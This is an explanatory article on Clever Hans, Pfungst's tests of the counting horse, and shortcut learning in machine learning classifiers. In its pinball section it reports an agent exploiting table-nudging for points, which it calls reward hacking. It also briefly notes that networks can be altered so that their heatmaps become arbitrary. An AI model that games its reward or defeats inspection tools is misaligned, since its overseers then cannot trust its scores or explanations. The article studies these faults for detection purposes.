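# Clever Hans: the counting horse as a name for models that are right for the wrong reasons

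## What did Clever Hans do, and how did Pfungst find out?

Clever Hans (*der kluge Hans*) was a horse in Berlin who seemed, in the early 1900s, to count, calculate, read and tell the time. In the autumn of 1904 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching his questioners. The horse began tapping his hoof when the questioner leaned forward and stopped when the questioner's head came up, often by a millimetre or less. Scientists now use the term "Clever Hans effect" for cases where an unintended cue produces a right answer and observers mistake that answer for evidence of the ability they are testing. Machine learning researchers also use the name for models that do well on a test for the wrong reason.

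### The horse and the commission

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent four years teaching Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots. He showed the horse for free at about noon each day in a courtyard in the north of the city. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports that Hans, asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, tapped 9 for the numerator and then 10 for the denominator. He also gave the factors of 28, spelled words, identified musical notes, and gave the date of the following Friday when told that the eighth of the month was a Tuesday. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

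Hans performed most of these feats by tapping with his right forefoot, because von Osten had assigned numbers to letters, musical notes, playing cards and weekdays. A horse that could tell when to stop tapping would get all of those questions right, whatever the subject.

Many people suspected fraud, but Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away, among them the zoologist and traveller Schillings, who had arrived a sceptic. Carl Stumpf, director of the Psychological Institute at the University of Berlin, used a newspaper to call for an investigation. Thirteen men took part, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and a member of the veterinary college. They each watched a different part of von Osten's body, such as his eyes or his right hand. On 12 September 1904 they signed a statement saying that they had found no tricks and ruling out unintentional signs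 of the familiar kinds. They recommended further study and gave no opinion on whether the horse could think, though many people thought they had.

Stumpf, Pfungst and a colleague, E. von Hornbostel, worked with Hans from 13 October to 29 November 1904, and Stumpf reported the explanation on 9 December. Pfungst's full account appeared as a book in German in 1907 and in English in 1911.

### Questions to which nobody knew the answer

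Pfungst compared tests with knowledge, in which the questioner knew the right answer, to tests without knowledge, in which neither the questioner nor (as far as Pfungst could arrange it) anyone else present knew it. He alternated the two so that nobody could blame a run of failures on the horse being tired or sulky.

To test reading, Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals on them, held so that no person could see the faces. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Each man knew only his own number, so only Hans could know the sum. The two men then told each other their numbers, and Pfungst repeated the problem. The share of right answers in four of these series was as follows:

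| Task | With knowledge | Without knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a written word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans's wrong answers were far off. When von Osten himself asked without knowing the numbers on the cards, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 and 17 for a 10, but he tapped both correctly once von Osten knew them.

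A bystander who knows the answer can easily spoil a test in which the questioner does not. In one series, Pfungst asked on which weekday certain dates fell, and Hans got 4 of 14 right although the questioner did not know the answers. The horse's keeper was standing by and had worked out the weekdays for those four dates, all of them close to the day of the test. When Pfungst moved to more distant dates, the keeper no longer knew the answers and Hans failed.

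These results are strong evidence that Hans was not calculating, but von Osten could still explain them. He held that the horse could sense when a questioner didn't know the answer, lost respect for him and deliberately answered wrongly. To rule out this explanation, Pfungst needed a test in which the questioner knew the answer and Hans still failed.

### Blocking the horse's view

Von Osten also believed that Hans could hear well enough to pick up a question spoken only inwardly. Pfungst found that he could leave the question out altogether and Hans would still tap the number Pfungst had in mind. Whatever guided the horse therefore had to reach him during the tapping. Pfungst planned to eliminate the senses one at a time and started with sight.

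Pfungst fitted Hans with blinders 15 centimetres square and stood to the horse's right, where Hans could hear him. Hans strained so hard to see him that Pfungst had to sort the tests afterwards by whether the horse had managed it. In the 56 tests in which Hans saw the questioner, 89% of the answers were right. In the 35 in which he certainly did not, only two answers (6%) were right. Pfungst could not classify another 11 tests. The questioner's knowledge was the same throughout, so ignorance could not explain the failures. Nor could the discomfort of the blinders, since Hans also wore them when he answered correctly.

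Earlier trials with blinders had seemed to show that Hans did not need to see the questioner, because von Osten's blinders only partly blocked his view. They were too small and stood out at a wide angle from the head, so they covered only the rear part of his field of view, and he could often peer over the edge. In 108 tests with these blinders, Pfungst could classify only 25 as "not seen", and Hans answered 24% of those correctly. Pfungst had to leave another 39 undecided, and Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted the undecided tests as tests without sight, which made Hans appear to answer about half the questions correctly without seeing the questioner.

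### The cue

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk slightly forward, apparently to see the hoof better, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans swung his foot back to its resting place. If von Osten straightened up fully, the answer ended there. If he stayed a little bent, Hans added one last tap with his left foot, which spectators had taken for emphasis.

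The same mechanism accounted for other apparent signs of intelligence. Hans tapped large numbers faster, as if he wanted to finish a dull task sooner. Pfungst showed that the horse's speed depended on how far the questioner leaned, and von Osten leaned further when he expected a long count. Hans was also often wrong by exactly one, which looked like a counting mistake. Pfungst traced these errors to questioners who relaxed their attention a moment too early or too late.

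The movements were very small. Pfungst later estimated from laboratory measurements that von Osten's head rose by no more than a fifth of a millimetre, though the brim of his hat enlarged the movement by about half. Schillings moved four or five times as far. Neither man knew he was moving, and Pfungst had worked successfully with Hans for some time before he noticed that his own head moved too.

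To test whether the questioner raised his head before Hans stopped tapping or in response to it, two observers started stop-watches at an agreed tap. One stopped his watch when he saw the questioner's head jerk, and the other when he saw Hans begin to draw back his foot. With Pfungst as questioner, the head moved first in 92% to 100% of the tests, depending on the series. With Schillings, it moved first in 74% to 100%.

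The results with von Osten were much weaker. In the first round, three observers found the expected order in 44%, 62% and none of their tests. The third, Stumpf, recorded the reverse order in all eight of his. In the second round, the figures rose to 60%, 88% and 48%, with the reverse order in 20%, none and 22%, and a tie in the rest. Pfungst attributed the rise to practice in seeing a very slight movement and treated the second round as the true standard. He may well be right, but he chose that round after seeing the results, and von Osten refused to sit for a third, so the timing evidence for von Osten is suggestive at best.

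### Making the movements on purpose

In addition to the stop-watch measurements, Pfungst tested the signals by giving them deliberately. Hans did nothing while Pfungst stood upright, whatever the question, but began to tap when he stooped, even if he was only jotting down a note and had asked nothing. Lowering his head was enough to start the tapping in 29 of 30 tests. Pfungst then told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and did not move until 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. Pfungst reports these tests with their counts in his book, although according to some later accounts he never managed to steer the horse to wrong answers this way.

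Pfungst also found that Hans stopped tapping when a person raised their head, an arm or their whole body. Sideways movements, or reaching into the pocket that held the carrots, had no effect. Schillings had earlier tried to distract Hans with gestures, but he used ones the horse did not respond to, so he reasonably inferred that Hans was not relying on sight.

Hans's defenders also argued that the horse had sometimes been right when the questioner was wrong. Pfungst found seven such reports. In one, Count zu Castell believed that the date was the seventh of September, and Hans correctly tapped 8. Pfungst answered that a distracted questioner makes mistakes in arithmetic and also lets his head come up a tap or two late, and that the two errors occasionally cancel. He thought this explanation certain or very probable in four of the cases, but conceded that the records of the other three were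 too thin to explain them. He was explaining the cases after the fact, but seven anecdotes carry little weight against dozens of failures under controlled conditions.

Hans's errors in another kind of task give independent support. Von Osten would lay out a row of coloured cloths and tell Hans to fetch one. In 73% of his 63 errors with von Osten, Hans went to the cloth right next to the correct one. We would expect this if he was walking in the direction that von Osten's head and body faced, whereas a horse with a shaky grasp of colour words might mix up particular colours.

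### Pfungst in the part of the horse

The movements that cued Hans might still have been an odd habit of von Osten, Schillings and a few others. In November 1904 Pfungst began tests at the Psychological Institute in which he took the part of Hans. A person stood at his right and concentrated on a number, and Pfungst tapped with his hand until he thought he saw a signal to stop. He tested 25 people, including children of five and six, and told none of them what he was looking for. All but two made the same involuntary movements, which were seldom larger than a millimetre. The two exceptions were scientists who thought very abstractly, and one of them had never managed to get a response from the horse.

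Pfungst then attached levers to his subjects' heads to record the movements on a revolving drum of smoked paper. He himself took about 0.3 seconds to react to the head jerk, the same time he estimated for Hans.

Hans could have learned the cue without being trained to obey a signal, and Pfungst thought it very unlikely that von Osten had trained him that way. Pfungst proposed that Hans learned it from the carrots von Osten gave him when the number of taps was right. The pins, balls and spoken words changed from one lesson to the next, but von Osten's body straightened at the last tap in every rewarded trial, so Hans learned to respond to that movement. As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and the movement shrank, until practised observers could no longer see it. This account is conjecture, because nobody watched it happen, but it fits von Osten's conduct. He lent the horse out freely,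 asked for a scientific inquiry and turned down large offers from a vaudeville company.

### Three checks

Pfungst's work contains three checks that apply beyond horses. The first is to withhold the answer from the questioner. If performance collapses, the answer was coming from the questioner, but the tester still does not know how. The second is to block the suspected cue and leave the task unchanged, which identifies the channel if the block is complete. The third is to give the cue without the task, or to give a cue that contradicts the correct answer, as Pfungst did when he got Hans to answer 14 for 3 plus 4. If the subject follows the cue to a wrong answer, the cue is enough to produce the behaviour.

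Thirteen attentive men had watched von Osten and noticed no cues, so watching closely is not an adequate safeguard. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, the psychologist Beran (2012) complains that papers on animal cognition still assure readers that the experimenter looked straight ahead and gave no feedback, which he thinks nobody can know. He argues that a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. When he was a student working with chimpanzees at a computer, he had orders never to look at the screen during a trial. He also cites an experiment by Lit and colleagues in which handlers of drug and explosives detection dogs reported more alerts at spots they wrongly believed held the target scent.

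Schmidjell, Range, Huber and colleagues (2012) explain in *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* that animal researchers use the horse's name for this whole class of false positives. Safeguards against them still vary. In *Effect of horse sleep behavior on performance*, a recent experiment on learning in horses, the main safeguard was an experienced trainer who watched the experimenters' posture and gaze during the tests of the first 6 of 16 horses. This is better than nothing, but a similar safeguard failed with Hans in 1904.

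### The name in machine learning

In machine learning, a model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These examples, called training data, might be many thousands of photographs, each labelled with what it shows. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. Developers then run the model on a test set of examples kept out of training and count how many it gets right. A benchmark is a test set that many groups share, with an agreed scoring method. Benchmark scores are a large part of the evidence for what models can do.

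Such a score can have the same weakness as an exhibition in von Osten's courtyard. The questioner there nearly always knew the answer, so a thousand more exhibitions would have produced many more right answers, but nobody would have learned anything new from them. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the collected data but is not part of the task. The rise of von Osten's head was such a feature, since it coincided with the correct number but had nothing to do with arithmetic. If a spurious correlation holds in both the training data and the test set, a model can learn it as a shortcut and still score well.

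A Clever Hans predictor is a trained model that scores well by relying on such a cue, like the image classifier that recognised horses partly by a caption printed on many of the photographs. The comparison is loose in one respect, because Hans took his cue from a person who knew the answer, and Pfungst could withhold the answer from that person. An image classifier takes its cue from the picture, so anyone checking it has to work out which part of the picture it is using.

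## How was the same fault found in image classifiers?

An early use of the horse's name in machine learning came from music analysis. From about 2014, the computer scientist Bob Sturm called a program a "horse" if it appeared to solve a problem but was really doing something else. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) analysed a neural network that sorted half-minute recordings of ballroom music into seven dances and got 190 of 206 test recordings right. The recordings were compiled to test the recognition of rhythmic patterns, so the score seemed to show that the network could distinguish the rhythm of a cha-cha from that of a waltz.

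Sturm changed the tempo of each recording in steps of 1%, leaving the pitch alone, until the network changed its answer. With changes of at most 6%, he could lower the network's score to chance level (14.3%) or raise it to 100%. Shifting the pitch by as much as 16% made little difference. He chose the tempo change separately for each recording, so playing everything 6% faster would not necessarily ruin the network's score. But a waltz played 6% slower is still a waltz, and a network that had learned its rhythm should not have changed its answer so easily.

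In another test, Sturm generated 6,020 random rhythms with jive instruments at jive tempo, all with four beats to the bar. The network classified 447 of them with maximum confidence, including 128 as jives and 122 as waltzes, although a waltz has three beats to the bar. Tempo matters in ballroom dancing, where competition rules prescribe it. It was a shortcut here because the recordings were supposed to test rhythm, so whether a cue is spurious depends on the task the designers had in mind.

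### The tag on the horse pictures

The best-known case in image recognition also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture region by region and passes the summary to a simple classifier. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table shows their average precision, which is 100 if a classifier ranks every picture containing the object above every picture without it.

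| Object | Fisher vector model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 |
| Mean of all 20 | 59.99 | 72.12 |

These scores would have raised doubts about how well the older model recognized dogs, but not horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead made heatmaps, which show how much each part of a photograph contributed to a model's decision. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's was brightest in the lower left corner, where the photograph had a source tag (a copyright watermark). About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag because they came from the same online collection. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

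Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer found a horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model found a horse. The first edit corresponds to Pfungst's blinders, and the second to his getting Hans to tap 14 for 3 plus 4. Across the test set, the Fisher vector model also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the deep network did not.

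The tag can't explain the whole score, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of those came from show-jumping events, where the model relied heavily on the hurdles. It recognised boats mostly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

Pfungst's other check, withholding the answer from the questioner, has no counterpart here. Hans's cue was also much better than the Fisher vector model's, because it worked for any question that somebody present could answer. The tag appeared with horses only because of where somebody had collected the photographs, and it would be useless for recognising horses in photographs from other sources.

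### How a heatmap gets its numbers

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their heatmaps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score that the classifier gives to a class, such as "horse", and divides that score among the pixels. The division obeys a conservation rule, which requires the relevances of all the pixels to add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Here $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ and $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for picture $x$. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The method works backwards through the layers, and at each neuron it divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

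$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, usually the input's value times its weight. One input can feed several neurons, so the outer sum adds up its shares from all of them.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 4 and two inputs, which contribute 6 and 2 to its total of 8. The first input gets 6/8 of the relevance, which is 3, and the second gets 2/8, which is 1. If the second input had contributed −2 instead, the total would be 4 and the inputs would get 6 and −2. The relevances still add up to 4, and the negative one marks evidence against the class.

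The rule has several versions. For the deep image classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues used one that divides the relevance separately among the supporting and the opposing inputs, with weights of 2 and −1. With contributions of 6 and −2, this version gives relevances of 8 and −4, which also add up to 4. Two people could therefore draw different heatmaps of the same decision, both satisfying conservation, without either making a mistake. This is one reason the edited pictures are stronger evidence than the heatmaps that led to them.

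### Aeroplanes and blue borders

Somebody still has to look at the heatmaps, which is slow work for thousands of pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts the heatmaps for one class into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 squares.
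3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, and record the links in a matrix $W$. Subtract $W$ from a diagonal matrix $D$ that holds each heatmap's number of links, and compute the eigenvalues of the result, $L = D - W$.
4. Look for a gap in the eigenvalues, and inspect the groups it points to.

The third step works because the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links to each other, so their eigenvalues are slightly above zero, with a sudden jump to the next one. For the Fisher vector model's horse pictures, the analysis found four groups. The model used the horse and rider in one group, the hurdles in another, and the tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones.

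The analysis also found a fault in the deep network, which had seemed to be the sound one of the two models. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded oblong ones by repeating the pixels along the edge. In pictures of aeroplanes in flight, this produced plain blue bands, and in one group of aeroplane pictures the relevance lay on those bands.

To check this, they filled out the pictures in other ways. Random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most, and sky blue lowered it much less. Adding plain bands of a suitable colour to pictures without aeroplanes raised the score. The network's heatmaps for aeroplanes generally centred on the aircraft, so it didn't depend mainly on the borders. But its designers had created the cue through a routine step in preparing the data, and a camera pointed at an empty sky might have set off false alarms.

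### The pinball player

Lapuschkin and colleagues also present a game-playing agent, but its behaviour is a different kind of problem from the classifiers'. The agent, a neural network, learned to play Atari's *Video Pinball* by maximising its score. It never used the flippers, and the heatmaps showed no relevance on them. Instead, it nudged the table to steer the ball through one scoring lane exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, then moved the ball to the other side and bounced it through a second lane for as long as it could.

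The agent's nudging would fail on a real pinball table, which shuts off after a few hard shoves. But the game permits nudging up to a limit, and the agent stayed within it, so its points were real and did not depend on an accident in its data. If its play was a fault, the fault lay in what the game rewards, which makes it reward hacking rather than a Clever Hans effect.

### Removing a cue

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the search to ImageNet and tried to repair the networks. They found watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks, Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, a grey border around mountain bikes, and mannequin heads above stoles.

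Anders and colleagues' first repair is to add the cue to pictures from every class and continue training. The cue then no longer indicates any one class, so the network has to rely on something else. Adding a cue such as a watermark is easier than removing it, because the watermark destroys the pixels underneath. The second repair needs no retraining. They look for a direction in the network's internal activations that separates pictures with the cue from pictures without it, then give every picture the same value along that direction. This suppresses the cue, but the network doesn't learn a better rule.

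The success of a repair is hard to measure on the benchmark, because removing a cue that helps there should lower the network's score. Anders and colleagues therefore also tested the networks on pictures to which they had added the cue. When every picture had a jigsaw pattern, the accuracy of a network given ordinary further training collapsed, while the repaired network recovered to about 50%. The garbage-truck watermark didn't lower either network's accuracy much, and the repair made almost no difference, which suggests that a cue that shows up clearly in a heatmap may matter little to the results.

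Their medical example used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured plasters appeared only beside ordinary moles, so a network that relied on the plasters could mistake a cancer next to one for something harmless. When the researchers shifted the network's activations in the "plaster" direction, the average probability it gave to the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.30 at one layer and to 0.11 at a deeper one. The second repair brought the probability back to 0.96 at the first of these layers.

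That recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the repair removed the same direction that the researchers had just added. They acknowledge this, and also examined heatmaps of real photographs with plasters, in which the repair at the deeper layer moved relevance from the plaster to the mole. This is reasonable evidence that the network used the plasters, but it doesn't measure how many lesions the network would have misdiagnosed because of them.

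### Models trained without labels

These image classifiers all learned from labelled pictures. Many developers now start with a general model trained on unlabelled or captioned pictures, then train a small classifier on top of it. If the general model relies on a bad cue, every classifier built on it could too. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tested this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), using chest X-rays and PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions.

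Researchers combined 2,597 older scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 scans from a GitHub collection, 342 of them positive. On the test set, a classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, calculated as the average of its accuracies on positive and negative scans. It classified every NIH scan correctly. On the GitHub scans alone, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative ones.

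The overall score was weak evidence that the model had learned anything about lungs. All 70 positive test scans came from GitHub, but only 25 of the 70 negative ones did, so a rule that called every GitHub scan positive and every NIH scan negative would have scored 82%. Kauffmann and colleagues used a version of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. In two pairs of positive scans, the model treated the images as similar because of text printed on them. Such text could plausibly explain the false alarms, though the two collections also differed in other ways, and 25 negative GitHub scans is a small sample.

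Their tests on ordinary photographs are more convincing, because they changed the cue or selected pictures that contained it. They built classifiers for 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish on three general models. They compared these with a network trained on labels from the start. Then they put a logo on every truck picture, and for fish they kept only the pictures that also showed people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

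| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered only CLIP's accuracy. CLIP had been trained to match pictures to text, so it was likely to learn to respond to writing. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy with the logo rose back to 85.0%. The fish results are less clear because the network trained with labels also lost two points, compared with 7.5 for Barlow Twins.

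Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such cues come more from the learning method than from the data. The comparison only partly supports this, because CLIP differed in both its training data and its learning method.

They also tested a simple program that inspects factory products by comparing each photograph with photographs of sound ones. When they switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed out fine noise, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. It had been relying partly on the noise. Blurring its input largely fixed the problem.

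### Cues that heatmaps miss

Heatmaps can reveal cues that nobody suspects, as they did with the source tag and the blue borders, but people can also miss such cues when they inspect heatmaps by eye. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes before they ran Spectral Relevance Analysis, and they missed the borders.

The automated search also misses some cues. Anders and colleagues made ten versions of a collection of handwritten digits, colouring a fifth of the examples of one digit in each version, and trained a separate network on each. The network trained on coloured 8s tended to classify other coloured digits as 8 too, so it had learned the cue, but the analysis did not detect it.

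On ImageNet, they scored all 1,000 classes by how sharply the heatmaps fell into groups, and checked 103 of the classes by hand. A high score was a good sign that a class contained a suspicious cue, but a score among the 20 lowest did not rule one out. A person also had to decide which groups were faulty, because the most distinct ones were not always the problem. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and the classifier relied on bare male torsos in the third.

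Anders and colleagues also cite work showing that people can alter a network so that its heatmaps become arbitrary while its predictions stay the same. That takes deliberate effort, so it matters most when the person supplying the network has something to hide.

A harder problem for honest users is that a heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not which feature of that spot matters. Researchers usually add together the relevance of a pixel's red, green and blue values. If a network recognised an 8 by its colour, such a heatmap would still highlight the digit, and the network would appear to be using its shape. Anders and colleagues kept the three colours separate in their digit test because they had planted a colour cue themselves, but someone who didn't suspect colour would have had no reason to do so.

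## Why does training teach the wrong cue, and can it teach the wrong goal?

The classifiers that relied on source tags and blue borders had learned those rules from their training data, and the problem did not show in their test scores. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of how this happens. It lists the Clever Hans effect among the older names for the problem and cites Pfungst's book.

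### Four sets of decision rules

A decision rule connects a model's inputs to its outputs. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules into four sets, each lying inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, most of which are useless.
2. Rules that give the right answers on the training data. Some of them fail on any new example, because the model has only memorised the old ones.
3. Rules that also pass a same-distribution test, which uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples.
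4. The intended solution, which also passes shifted tests, where the examples differ systematically from the training examples.

A model that relies on a shortcut does well on test data that resembles its training data, but fails when the data changes so that the shortcut no longer works. Most benchmarks split one collection at random into training and test examples, so they can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution.

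Geirhos and colleagues illustrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures correctly using at least three cues: the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. This network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the objects appeared elsewhere.

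Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position. People choose shape because they have seen many objects move around, but the network had no such experience. The network was also fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel, so it could easily link particular places to particular answers. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, would have prevented the shortcut.

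### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Suppose that half the pictures in a collection show cats and half show dogs, and that a mark in the corner agrees with the label in 95% of them. One model looks only at the mark, and another recognises the animals perfectly. Their scores depend on the test:

| Test pictures | Mark only | Animal only |
|---|---|---|
| Mark agrees with the label in 95% (same distribution) | 95% | 100% |
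| Mark appears at random | 50% | 100% |
| Mark reversed, so that it agrees in 5% | 5% | 100% |

A real model may use both the mark and the animal. If it follows the mark in a fraction $q$ of the pictures and the animal in the rest, it scores $1 - 0.05q$ on the same-distribution test, $1 - 0.5q$ when the mark is random and $1 - 0.95q$ when it is reversed. A model that follows the mark in 60% of pictures would score 97%, 70% and 43%. On the same-distribution test, every possible mixture scores between 95% and 100%, so a developer could easily mistake the difference for ordinary error.

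In 1,000 training pictures, about 50 contradict the mark, and a model can get those right only by learning about the animals or by memorising the pictures. If the mark always matched the label, a rule based on the mark and a rule based on the animal would both fit the training data perfectly, and the learner's built-in biases would determine which one it learned.

Researchers often build such data on purpose. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the raw pictures. The paper argues that networks learn high-variance features early in training, which would lead them to pick up colour before shape.

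### Why networks prefer the easier rule

Researchers call a learner's built-in preferences its inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the architecture (the network's design), the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation method (the procedure for adjusting the weights).

The usual loss function for classifiers, cross-entropy, penalises confident mistakes heavily and confident right answers hardly at all. Once a cue gives the right answer on most examples, those examples cause only tiny adjustments, so training does little to make the network learn anything harder. The usual optimisation method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples and tends to find simple rules first.

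LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that in a simple case a two-layer network learns a shortcut cue before the true rule. The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ (exclusive or, XOR), so neither entry alone gives any information about it. The third entry is the cue, which usually equals the label. The network's weight on the cue grows exponentially.

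The outcome depends on the share of examples that contradict the cue. If that share shrinks towards zero fast enough as the strings get longer, the network's accuracy approaches 100% where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share stays constant, the network eventually learns XOR as well, though it does not forget the cue.

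The positions of the stars and moons also formed an XOR pattern, since neither height nor left-right position alone was enough to tell them apart. Geirhos and colleagues' network learned that pattern as its shortcut, while LaBonte and Muthukumar's network learned something easier than XOR instead. Whether a rule is easy therefore depends on the network and the other rules it could learn.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract and use it). The paper finds that a network may rely on a more available feature even when a less available one is more predictive. For instance, changing the size or colour of a picture's background altered how much models relied on the background.

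In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) tested this with artificial features that allow exact control of both properties. Each feature is a string of bits, and its value depends on whether a hidden half of those bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Longer strings are harder to learn. One experiment combined five short features, each right 60% of the time, with a sixth that was always right. Paren trained a fully connected network and a small Transformer, the design behind most language models, on 8,000 examples. Both reached about 99.9% accuracy in training, but when the sixth feature was 10 bits or longer, they mostly did not learn to use it.

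In Paren's other experiments, the Transformer handled unreliable features better than the fully connected network did, but handled long features worse. This suggests that architecture affects which feature a model learns, but the Transformer also had about 35 times as many weights and was trained with different settings.

### More data of the same kind

Collecting more pictures in the same way would not change the cat and dog scores. A mark that agrees with the label in 95% of a thousand pictures will agree in about 95% of a million. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large collections contain many shortcuts.

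The amount of data can still matter if the cue is imperfect, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out when. They treat learning as compression: a learner looks for the shortest description of the training labels, which consists of a rule plus whatever the rule leaves uncertain. The cost in bits is

$$J(p) = L(p) + N \cdot e(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of rule $p$, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $e(p)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify each label once the rule is known. A cue rule is short but leaves more uncertainty than the intended rule. The two cost the same when

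$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{intended}} - L_{\text{cue}}}{e_{\text{cue}} - e_{\text{intended}}}$$

and the learner should switch to the intended rule beyond that point.

In the cat and dog example, knowing the mark leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about each label, while knowing the animal leaves none. If the intended rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe, the switch to it should come at about 7,000 pictures. If the mark agreed with the label 99% of the time, it would leave only 0.08 bits, and the switch would come at about 25,000 pictures. With perfect agreement, the longer rule saves nothing, so there would be no switch however many pictures were used.

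Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, using training sets of many sizes. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and moved to shape when they had more. In a second set-up, the pictures also had watermarks, which predicted the label better than shape but came in many patterns that a network had to memorise. These networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data. With more data they moved to the watermarks and became less robust. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976.

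This is good evidence for the theory in a controlled setting, but it doesn't explain why some features are easy to learn. Marty and colleagues estimated the length of a rule from how quickly a network learned it when no other feature was useful. To predict a switch in a new problem, someone would first have to know the competing features and train networks on each.

Pooling several datasets can create shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds that robots' control programs are prone to shortcuts when each dataset has little variety and the datasets differ greatly from one another. The two sets of chest X-rays that Kauffmann and colleagues used also differed greatly from each other. More data helps most when it includes cases where the cue doesn't match the label.

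### Who decides that a cue is spurious?

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, develop this into an objection. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal, but they found very few machine learning papers that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or caused harm.

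These standards can conflict. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tides and brightness are correlated, though neither causes the other. The correlation is stable and could be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is desirable is a judgement based on the developers' purposes, not a fixed statistical property.

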